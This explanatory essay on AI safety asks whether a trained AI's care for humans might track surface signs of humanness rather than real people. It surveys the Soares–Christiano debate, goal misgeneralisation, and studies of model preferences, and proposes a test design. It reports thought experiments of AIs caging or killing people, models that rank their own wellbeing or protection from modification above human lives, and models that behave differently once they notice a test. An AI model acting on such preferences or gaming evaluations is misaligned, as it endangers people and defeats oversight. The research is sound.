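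Soares answered that "caring about weak agents" is too loose a description to be reassuring. He renamed Christiano's property *pseudokindness* and pointed to two choices it leaves open.

An AI has to decide what counts as an agent and what would satisfy one. Soares, whose example happens to be a baby, asks whether an AI that set out to satisfy the baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. An AI might also grant people their wishes, with the result that only those who wished most carefully survived. Soares thinks humans make these choices in one particular way, for reasons special to humans, and that an AI would probably make them differently.

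The baby schema analogy concerns only who counts. A doll is the wrong object for care, however well someone looks after it. Most of Soares's examples concern what counts as helping, with an AI that has the right object but treats it badly. The owner of a pug is closer to this case, since the dog and the affection are both real. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses a similar worry from the writer Brian Christian, that powerful AI might become a distorted kind of caregiver to people and spoil them into passivity. An AI could do this even if it passed every test for telling people from puppets.

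Christiano thought Soares was making ordinary decency sound more mysterious than it is, because someone who tries to help a creature and sees that it hates the help will normally try something else. Soares replied that the creatures might welcome every step and still end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start. By the end of the exchange, Soares gave somewhat more weight, at least one chance in a thousand, to the possibility that an AI would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred instead of killing them.

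Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, made the argument closest to baby schema. If an AI extended consideration to something human-like, he expected it to use a "superstimuli-human-ideal" as its standard and to find that ideal more deserving than any current human. He suggested that for a language model, the ideal might be a mental process much better suited than a human's to producing internet text, though he called this example very speculative.

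The infant studies support Habryka's idea less than one might expect. A supernormal human is possible only if the response to human features keeps growing beyond the range of real humans, but the appeal of infant features seems to level off near the range of real infants, or not far beyond it. Nobody knows whether an AI's learned concern would also level off.

Habryka also doubted that any concern would survive long reflection. People once worried about what the gods wanted and stopped when they no longer found gods a useful idea, and an AI might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, found it implausible that humans who reflected for longer would choose to let existing people die. Another participant argued that an agent that started with any kindness would steer its own development toward something still recognisably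 kind. This reply is strong if the agent can foresee where its changes will lead, but weaker against a slow drift in which each step looks fine, which was Soares's point about the creatures.

### Cheaper than a person

An AI that valued things by their humanness cues could fill its galaxies with puppets even if it valued each puppet less than a person, because a puppet might take much less energy to keep. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a living person scores 100 on these cues and takes 50 units of energy, which is 2 points per unit. A puppet that scored 150 for the same energy would be a supernormal human and yield 3 points per unit. A puppet that scored only 60 but took 1 unit of energy would yield 60 points per unit.

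Yudkowsky and Soares make this kind of argument from efficiency. A central point in the resources for their book's fifth chapter, *Its Favorite Things*, is that humans are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. The book also has a series of stories, retold by Alexander, about Mink, a chatbot trained to maximise user engagement. In the simplest, Mink becomes superintelligent, locks people in cages and forces them to chat with delight around the clock. With "one minor complication", Mink prefers synthetic chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built to be perfectly engaged. With a slightly larger complication, it finds that certain strings of nonsense set off its sense of engagement better than any conversation does.

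Mink is the clearest example in this literature of a system that keeps the signs of humanness and discards the people. But Mink never had any concern for its users. Its makers wanted engagement, and it learned to pursue something like engagement. The story shows how a preference could shift from people to signs of them, but not that concern for someone's welfare would shift as easily. Concern is partly about how things go for the other person, and a puppet has no welfare to improve. Whether this difference would protect people depends on whether the AI's concern tracks their welfare or only the usual signs of it, such as thanks and smiles.

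The comparison of resources needed also depends on the system trying to get as much as possible of what it values. People mostly don't treat their affections that way. A participant in the 2023 thread observed that a nice person isn't trying to be maximally nice, and a parent who loves two children doesn't conclude that forty who were cheaper to raise would be better. An AI that cared in this more ordinary way would have no reason to make puppets. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that powerful systems are likely to get what they most prefer, including an arrangement of the world that no parent could bring about.

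*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another answer on the book's website, describes ways an AI could care slightly about people and still produce bad results. In some, the AI has a different idea of who counts as a person. It might decide that all living things are people, more or less equally, and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals. It might copy human brains into a computer and regard the copies as the people it cares about. In other cases, the AI might permanently hold humanity to the values of the 2020s, or preserve humanity in an altered form that better suited its other preferences, just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites.

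They also reject the hope of partial success, in which an AI has all the human values at a low weight and eventually devotes a few resources to them. A system with only some of the values may never devote any to people. They warn against assuming that an AI that behaves nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice.

Neither of them predicts a future of puppets or edited humans. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also on the site, says an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone while using the Earth for some other purpose. They also doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from the ideas in their training data, a tendency they suspect is peculiar to humans. Their view therefore supports only part of the analogy. They accept that training misses its target, but they expect the result to be too strange to count as misdirected care.

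### How cues might lead to compassion

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, has tried to explain how cues could give rise to human compassion. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, from 2024, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns during life. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows instructions in the genes and supplies innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Social instincts such as compassion and spite also depend on innate drives from the steering subsystem.

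Compassion is hard for genes to build in because they can't describe a particular friend. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem has crude detectors for signs of a person, such as a face or a voice. In this account, the learning subsystem comes to predict when these detectors will respond, so the reaction spreads to people we are only thinking about.

If Byrnes is right, a response that begins with cues can later occur without them. A letter from a friend in trouble can move the reader to go and help, even though the reader can't see the friend's face or hear their voice. People can cry over characters in novels for the same reason. The response can also fail with actual people, a possibility Byrnes explores in *Social drives 1*, which traces what he calls "sympathy reward" from compassion to dehumanisation.

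In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge proposes that empathy may not need a special drive. A brain learns to predict how good or bad a situation will be for itself. It represents another person's pain somewhat as it represents its own, so it also predicts something bad when it sees that pain, which makes the sight unpleasant. Millidge describes the idea as speculative. If it is right, an AI might get some empathy without anyone designing it, but that empathy would depend on how closely others resemble the AI, and other AIs probably resemble it most.

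### Objections and replies

One objection is that a capable AI would presumably tell a puppet from a person at least as well as people tell a doll from a baby. People may like a doll's cheeks, but they don't take a broken doll to hospital. Christiano similarly argued that human kindness isn't just a failure to tell relatives from strangers, since humans can easily tell them apart and still care a little about strangers. Part of the reply is that knowledge doesn't always cancel the response. In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, someone who knew that anime faces are designed to look cute gave a language model one anyway, and after about a week felt that talking to it was like talking to a human. The other part is a comparison with evolution. People who use contraception know what sex evolved for, but that knowledge gives them no reason to want more children. An AI could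 likewise understand that its developers meant real people and still prefer puppets. Parents protect a real baby because they care about it as well as knowing what it is. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that an AI would be fooled, but not a reason to think it would care about the difference.

A model trained on language may represent people themselves, not just the signs of a person. Lorenz's jackdaws could rely only on the sight of something black and dangling. Human writing is full of dolls, ghosts, impostors and actors pretending to be in pain, so anyone who learns to predict it has to learn the difference between a person and the appearance of one. Participants in a 2024 discussion of the same dispute added that language carries a good deal of human niceness, and that further training on human ratings seems to increase it. This argument is the best reason to think that step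 6 might be false. The standard reply is that a system can represent something correctly without valuing it, as a con man understands trust. Byrnes grants that today's language models are basically fine, which he attributes mainly to their imitation of human data. But he expects reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to matter more over time, and he expects a new kind of AI eventually that doesn't learn by imitation at all. How far the objection holds is therefore partly a factual question that experiments with trained models can help answer.

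People respond to infant-like features in robins and stuffed pandas, but they also run children's hospitals, and Christiano takes this partial kindness as evidence that real concern can have messy origins. One serious reply is that human kindness is patchy. People spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them, and a picture of a calf made steak only slightly less appealing. Humans might not want to receive that kind of concern. Another reply came from a participant in the 2024 discussion, who argued that people learned to care for one another well only because those who received bad care could complain, resist or leave, which corrected the carers over thousands of years. Animals have had far less chance to correct anyone, and humans would have little chance to correct an AI much more powerful than themselves. Christiano's point still counts against the claim that kindness from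 an AI is next to impossible, but it is much weaker evidence that the kindness would be good.

Unlike evolution, developers can anticipate the misfire. They could reward a system in training for distinguishing a person who needs help from a character who only sounds as if he does. None of the writers in these exchanges puts the objection quite this way, but it follows from the difference between a blind process and one that people direct. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply with the example of Mink, which says throughout its training that it wants good conversations with humans, because saying so keeps the company happy, and which may even believe it. A system that cares about people would behave well in training, but so would one that cares about the signs, as long as the two occur together. Extra training cases would help most where somebody has thought of how one might occur without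 the other.

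## What trained AI systems respond to, and how to test it, 2020 to 2026

The dispute about learned concern is partly a factual one about which feature a system learns to respond to when either of two would have earned it the same reward in training. Researchers first studied this question in systems that sort pictures and play simple games, where nobody's welfare is at stake.

### Stars, moons and coins

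*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that had learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept to this pattern. But when a star appeared where the moons had been, the network labelled it a moon, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

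A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but fails under other conditions. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews cases in which a network identified an object in a photograph by its background or texture, and so gave a different answer when the same object appeared somewhere else. Networks tend to learn the easiest feature that is sufficient to get the training answers right. Researchers can create a shortcut deliberately by adding noise to the training images that is easier to learn than the objects. A network trained on those images performs very poorly on ordinary ones.

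The equivalent problem in a system that acts is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Di Langosco and colleagues trained a software agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end, so an agent heading for the coin would have made the same moves and earned the same reward as one heading for the right end.

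The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers suggest that reaching the end was easier to learn than getting the coin.

Researchers can infer little about a system's goal from its success rate unless they know how often it would succeed without that goal. An agent that ignores the coin can still pick it up by accident if the coin lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the displaced coin in 59 percent of levels, but a simple agent used for comparison got it in 55.5 percent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

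Researchers have found remedies for this failure. Di Langosco and colleagues found that it became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. The 2023 experiment also included an agent that trained on the original levels and kept learning in the new ones without any information about reward. It turned back for coins that the standard agent missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin agent to explain how a system can acquire the wrong goal, though by then it was as much an example of a problem researchers could fix, because they knew which two things to separate and could easily move the coin.

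### Whom language models favour

Language models learn from human writing, which contains far more information about people than a video game does about coins. Several recent studies have measured whom these models favour.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models a dilemma that psychologists had already given to people. A human and a chimpanzee are dying, and there is medicine for only one. The two are equally able to suffer, but their cognitive capacities vary between versions. People favoured the human in every version. The models showed no preference when the two had equal capacities, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it had more.

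This seems to be evidence against concern that follows a label, since the word "human" made no difference once the models had information about each patient's mind. But Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that cognitive capacity may have mattered because their wording drew attention to it. They don't know whether a plainly irrelevant trait would have mattered as much if stressed instead. In another dilemma, which didn't mention capacities, the models nearly always chose to save one human over a hundred dogs or pigs, more consistently than adults or children did.

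The models also objected more to the use of some animals than others. When asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating an animal, the models objected 95 percent of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but mostly did not object for pigs, cows and chickens. In a separate test with 1,003 remarks about using animals, such as praise for a leather jacket, models judged 69 percent of those about rabbits morally wrong, compared with 27 percent for sheep.

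A rabbit probably fits Lorenz's list better than a sheep, but people also keep rabbits as pets, and models objected more to fur (49 percent) than to meat (28 percent). We therefore can't tell from the results whether looks influenced the models, directly or through what people write about cute animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues propose, but did not run, an experiment that would help by varying "cuteness", intelligence, usefulness and other traits independently in short stories.

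Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find the weights behind models' choices between people. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, then gave each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that outcomes with higher numbers usually won. For *N* lives in a given country, they fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If *a* is the same for both, and the second country's *b* is higher by *d*, one life there is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the first. A gap of 2.3*a* gives a rate of ten to one.

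In one study, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some people. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's. The comparison between countries suggests that a country's name can change how much weight a model gives to equally real people. It doesn't show concern going to something that isn't a person, because everyone compared is human.

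Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that such numbers depend on what the model is doing when someone asks. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. Preferences about human life and the model's own survival were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but for none when writing news.

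The criticism doesn't refute the finding about GPT-4o, which was not one of the five models. The two ratios also measure different things, because Mazeika and colleagues compared numbers of lives and Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by another. But a single exchange rate from a single kind of question poorly describes whom a model cares about, so any test of concern would have to be repeated in several settings.

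In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models agreed with people when one patient was the better candidate on every count, but often disagreed with most people when each patient had different advantages. Models in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) rated the moral character of people who had suffered a minor harm 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale. Being a victim is weak evidence of good character, so this resembles the babyface effect, in which one fact about a person influences judgments about a different trait.

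### A taste for AI prose

If a model's preferences follow surface signs, those signs may not be human ones. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models prefer things described in the style of a language model. The study used 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five models wrote descriptions of the same items, and the models then chose between the human and AI versions. In the study's 2024 preprint, the prompt told the models to recommend one of the products to a client, even if they were more or less identical.

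The models chose the product description written by GPT-4 between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose it 36 percent of the time. The gap is harder to interpret for scientific papers, because research assistants also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60 percent of the time in the preprint. Poor human writing is unlikely to explain the product result, because sellers often hire professionals to write such descriptions, as Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues note in their *Reply to Yu et al* (2025).

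A reanalysis by Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, makes it unlikely that the models recognised and favoured their own work. On average, a model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the general appeal of each writer's text and each chooser's general habits. That difference could easily be chance, and the data would probably have revealed one of 3.4 points or more. Żatuchin also cites a study in which models gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, whoever had written it. The models may therefore be responding to familiar prose rather than authorship.

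The order of the options also affected the models' choices. In one run a model chose the first description 92 percent of the time, and in another a different model chose the second 89 percent of the time. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which stops this bias from favouring either kind of writer but pulls the results towards 50 percent.

The models were choosing products, papers and films, not deciding whom to help. Still, a seller who writes her own description could lose a sale because of a feature unrelated to what she is selling. Someone who asks for help in awkward, unfamiliar prose could be passed over for a similar reason, though the experiment did not test this.

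Models can also respond to a label when it is false. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that popular chatbots strongly associated their own names with good words. The preference vanished when researchers used the same models through a programming interface (API), which omits the opening instructions that name the model. Asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered Claude 2.0. The preference returned when the researchers told each model its real name. When they led a model to identify as a competitor, it favoured the competitor. The experiment comes close to separating a cue from its target, and the preference followed the cue, though the target was the model itself rather than a human.

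Models may also extend consideration to other AIs. Cassel and Azarbal (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models in seven settings where they interacted with other AI agents. The models often behaved as if they gave weight to the other agents' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more for models from their own family. Such consideration would be misplaced only if the other agents have no welfare, which is uncertain.

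### Training compassion

These studies measured preferences that developers had mostly not intended. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to instil one deliberately. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,700 artificial documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, in which attention to animal welfare appeared alongside good results. The model then scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a version trained on questions and answers.

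Although the documents never mentioned human welfare, the model also gave more compassionate answers about humans, scoring 11 percentage points higher than a version trained on documents about urban density. Brazilek and Tidmarsh take this as a sign that the model learned general compassion rather than a rule about animals. If so, concern learned for one kind of target can spread to another, much as people's tenderness towards babies might extend to puppies.

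Another possible explanation is that the model had only learned to sound compassionate. The training documents kept repeating phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", and the language model that graded the answers may have given high scores for that kind of wording. The researchers had not yet checked the grader against human judges. The gain over the question-and-answer version also disappeared after 5,000 further examples of ordinary training. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a later paper from the same organisation, used test questions with matched vocabulary to find which features of training text change a model's reasoning about animals. Matching the vocabulary is sensible because compassionate wording could otherwise be mistaken for concern.

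### What models know about who is there

A system can't direct its concern at real people unless it has some information about whether a real person is present. Researchers look for this information with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to study whether models can tell human writing from AI writing in German. The probes separated the two well in six open models, but the models' own answers did not, and the models often rated human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Commercial models also had trouble. In a pilot study, GPT-5.4 identified at most 7 percent of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14 percent.

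The models therefore contained the information but didn't use it properly in their answers. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training. Its answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries but came out backwards for chat messages. Training a system to notice people in one kind of text might likewise make it worse at noticing them in another.

Even a successful probe may be detecting only style. Laubrock found that a program that counted words and short phrases also separated human from AI texts well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises the same problem for a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, whose probes identified a user's age, gender, education and social class from Llama 2's internal activity with 91 to 98 percent accuracy. Chen's team took this as evidence that the model builds a picture of its user. But a classifier that used only the wording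 of the conversations, with no language model, did at least as well. The model may still have a picture of its user, but these results can't establish that.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a model's internal activity neatly grouped descriptions of readers by their wording rather than by the books those readers liked. A probe identified the readers' favourite genre correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the most common genre.

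Models also make mistakes about who is human even when they can read a whole conversation. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) tested three models on transcripts of a game in which middle-school pupils tried to spot AI players. The models did better than chance but much worse than people, and often answered "human". Two were small models from 2024, so stronger ones might do better. A model that assumes everyone is human could show concern for machines even if it doesn't value them.

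No published study seems to have varied the signs that a human is present independently of whether one is, and then measured whom a model helps. Researchers have varied nationality, species, task and wording. *Framing Matters* (2026) notes that models can give different answers to the same question worded differently, but that many experiments change the emotional content or other details along with the wording. Experiments that strictly preserve the facts across many kinds of decision are less common. Even these usually hold fixed the fact that matters here, whether anybody would be harmed.

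### Why ordinary data may not settle it

More training data might seem certain to teach a system the difference. A simple calculation shows why it may not. Suppose that 2,000 conversations, all invented, fall into four groups:

| | Person present | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a person | 995 | 5 |
| No such signs | 5 | 995 |

The correlation *r* between the signs and the person is 0.99. Now suppose that the right amount of help in each conversation is a constant, plus one weight if the signs are there, plus another weight if a person is there, plus random noise. An analyst who estimates the two weights from the data will get somewhat different answers from different samples. The variance of each estimate, which measures how much it would differ, is

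σ² / [*n* *s*² (1 − *r*²)],

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* is the number of conversations, and *s*² is the variance of the signs or the person, here 0.25 for each. If the signs and the person were uncorrelated, the last factor would be 1. At a correlation of 0.99 it is 0.0199, which makes the variance 1/0.0199, or about 50, times as large.

The typical error of each weight grows by the square root of this, about seven times. With noise of 1 point, the error rises from 0.045 to 0.32. If the true weights are 0 for the signs and 1 for the person, the analyst could easily estimate 0.3 and 0.7.

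The sum of the two weights is still estimated precisely, with a typical error of about 0.045. The 1,990 conversations in which the signs and the person agree all help to estimate that sum, but only the ten exceptions contain information about how to divide it between the two weights.

About 50 times as much data would restore the lost precision, and developers of language models have plenty of data. But the exceptions help only if somebody scores them correctly. If a script's pleas fool the person rating the conversation, that person rewards the system for responding to the signs, and collecting more such cases would make the wrong answer more certain. If the signs and the person always occurred together, as the coin agent's cue and goal did in training, no amount of data would separate them.

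Neural networks aren't linear models, so the factor of 50 doesn't carry over to them. They also have their own biases, which can determine which feature they rely on when the data don't. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments with artificial data in which one feature predicted the answer better and another was easier to extract. Linear models showed little bias towards the easier feature, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced that bias.

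A language model might use surface signs of a person more easily than the idea of a person, because a name or a cry for help appears in the text, while a person's presence usually has to be inferred. But a model trained on a large part of what humans have written may be able to use the idea of a person as easily as any word. The calculation doesn't settle which is true, so finding out would require testing the trained system.

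### A two-by-two test

A test would need many more of the cases that training data mostly lack. Suppose an AI assistant for a hospital pharmacy has an hour for its routine work and comes across a dangerous dose due that evening. Researchers create four versions:

- A named patient writes in the first person that she is frightened about the dose, and the records show that she is a real patient.
- The same dose belongs to a real patient but appears only as a line in a spreadsheet, under a number.
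- The frightened message is there, but the records show that the hospital invented the patient to train its staff.
- The invented patient appears only as a line in the spreadsheet.

The dose, the deadline and the work needed to correct it are the same each time. The researchers measure how many minutes the assistant spends on it. The figures below are invented to show what different systems might do.

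| Minutes spent on the dose | Responds to signs | Responds to people | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patient, with signs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Real patient, no signs | 12 | 46 | 12 |
| Invented patient, with signs | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Invented patient, no signs | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The three systems behave identically in the first and last rows, which would cover nearly all ordinary use. They differ only in the middle two.

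The researchers measure the effect of the signs by comparing each patient with and without them and averaging the two differences. For the first system, the signs add ((50 − 12) + (48 − 10)) / 2 = 38 minutes, while a real patient adds only 2. For the second, the signs add 4 minutes and a real patient adds 36.

The third system would never be fooled by an invented patient, but it would neglect a real one who didn't plead. Researchers who tested only whether AI systems care for invented patients would pass it. Its averages, 21 minutes for the signs and 19 for a real patient, are easy to misread because they make it look like a compromise between the other two.

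A fuller version would vary the strength of the signs, as Glocker's group did with infants' faces. The messages could range from a flat request to more distress than any real patient would express. If the assistant kept giving more time as the distress went beyond the human range, the signs would be acting as a supernormal stimulus. If its response levelled off, that would weaken the idea that an AI would prefer an exaggerated human to a real one.

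One weakness of the test is that the assistant never meets the patient, so the hospital record that identifies her as real is also a sign, though a more reliable one. A system that gave time to anyone with the word "real" in the file would appear to respond to people. The researchers could vary the evidence, using an admission date in one case and a nurse's note in another, and keep some kinds of evidence out of training. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends this kind of check, testing a system on proxies for the intended goal that it has not encountered before as well as on new examples of familiar ones. Varying the evidence would catch a system that relied on one word, but the assistant would still have only evidence of a person, as would a human pharmacist reading the file.

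Helping an invented patient isn't always a mistake, either. If the records leave a one-in-ten chance that the frightened woman exists, a careful assistant should probably look into her dose, because neglecting a real patient is much worse than wasting half an hour. The signs matter to such an assistant because they are evidence that someone may be at risk. Researchers would therefore need to ask it how likely that is, and compare its behaviour only across cases where it gives the same answer. Laubrock's results suggest that its answer may not match the information it holds, so researchers would want to use probes as well.

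The most awkward problem is that the assistant may notice it is being tested. Jotautaitė and colleagues raise this possibility for recent models, which might then give more acceptable answers than they would in real use. Laubrock cites research on one model that could already distinguish tests from ordinary use before fine-tuning, which strengthened the distinction.

An assistant that realises the hospital is simulated might behave well for its audience, but it might also look indifferent when it isn't. All four patients are invented, so an assistant that knew this and cared only about real people would have no reason to correct any of the doses. Running the test in a working hospital would solve that, but for the second row, researchers would have to leave a real patient's safety to an assistant that might ignore her. They could have a pharmacist correct every dose in time, provided the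 assistant didn't know the pharmacist was there.
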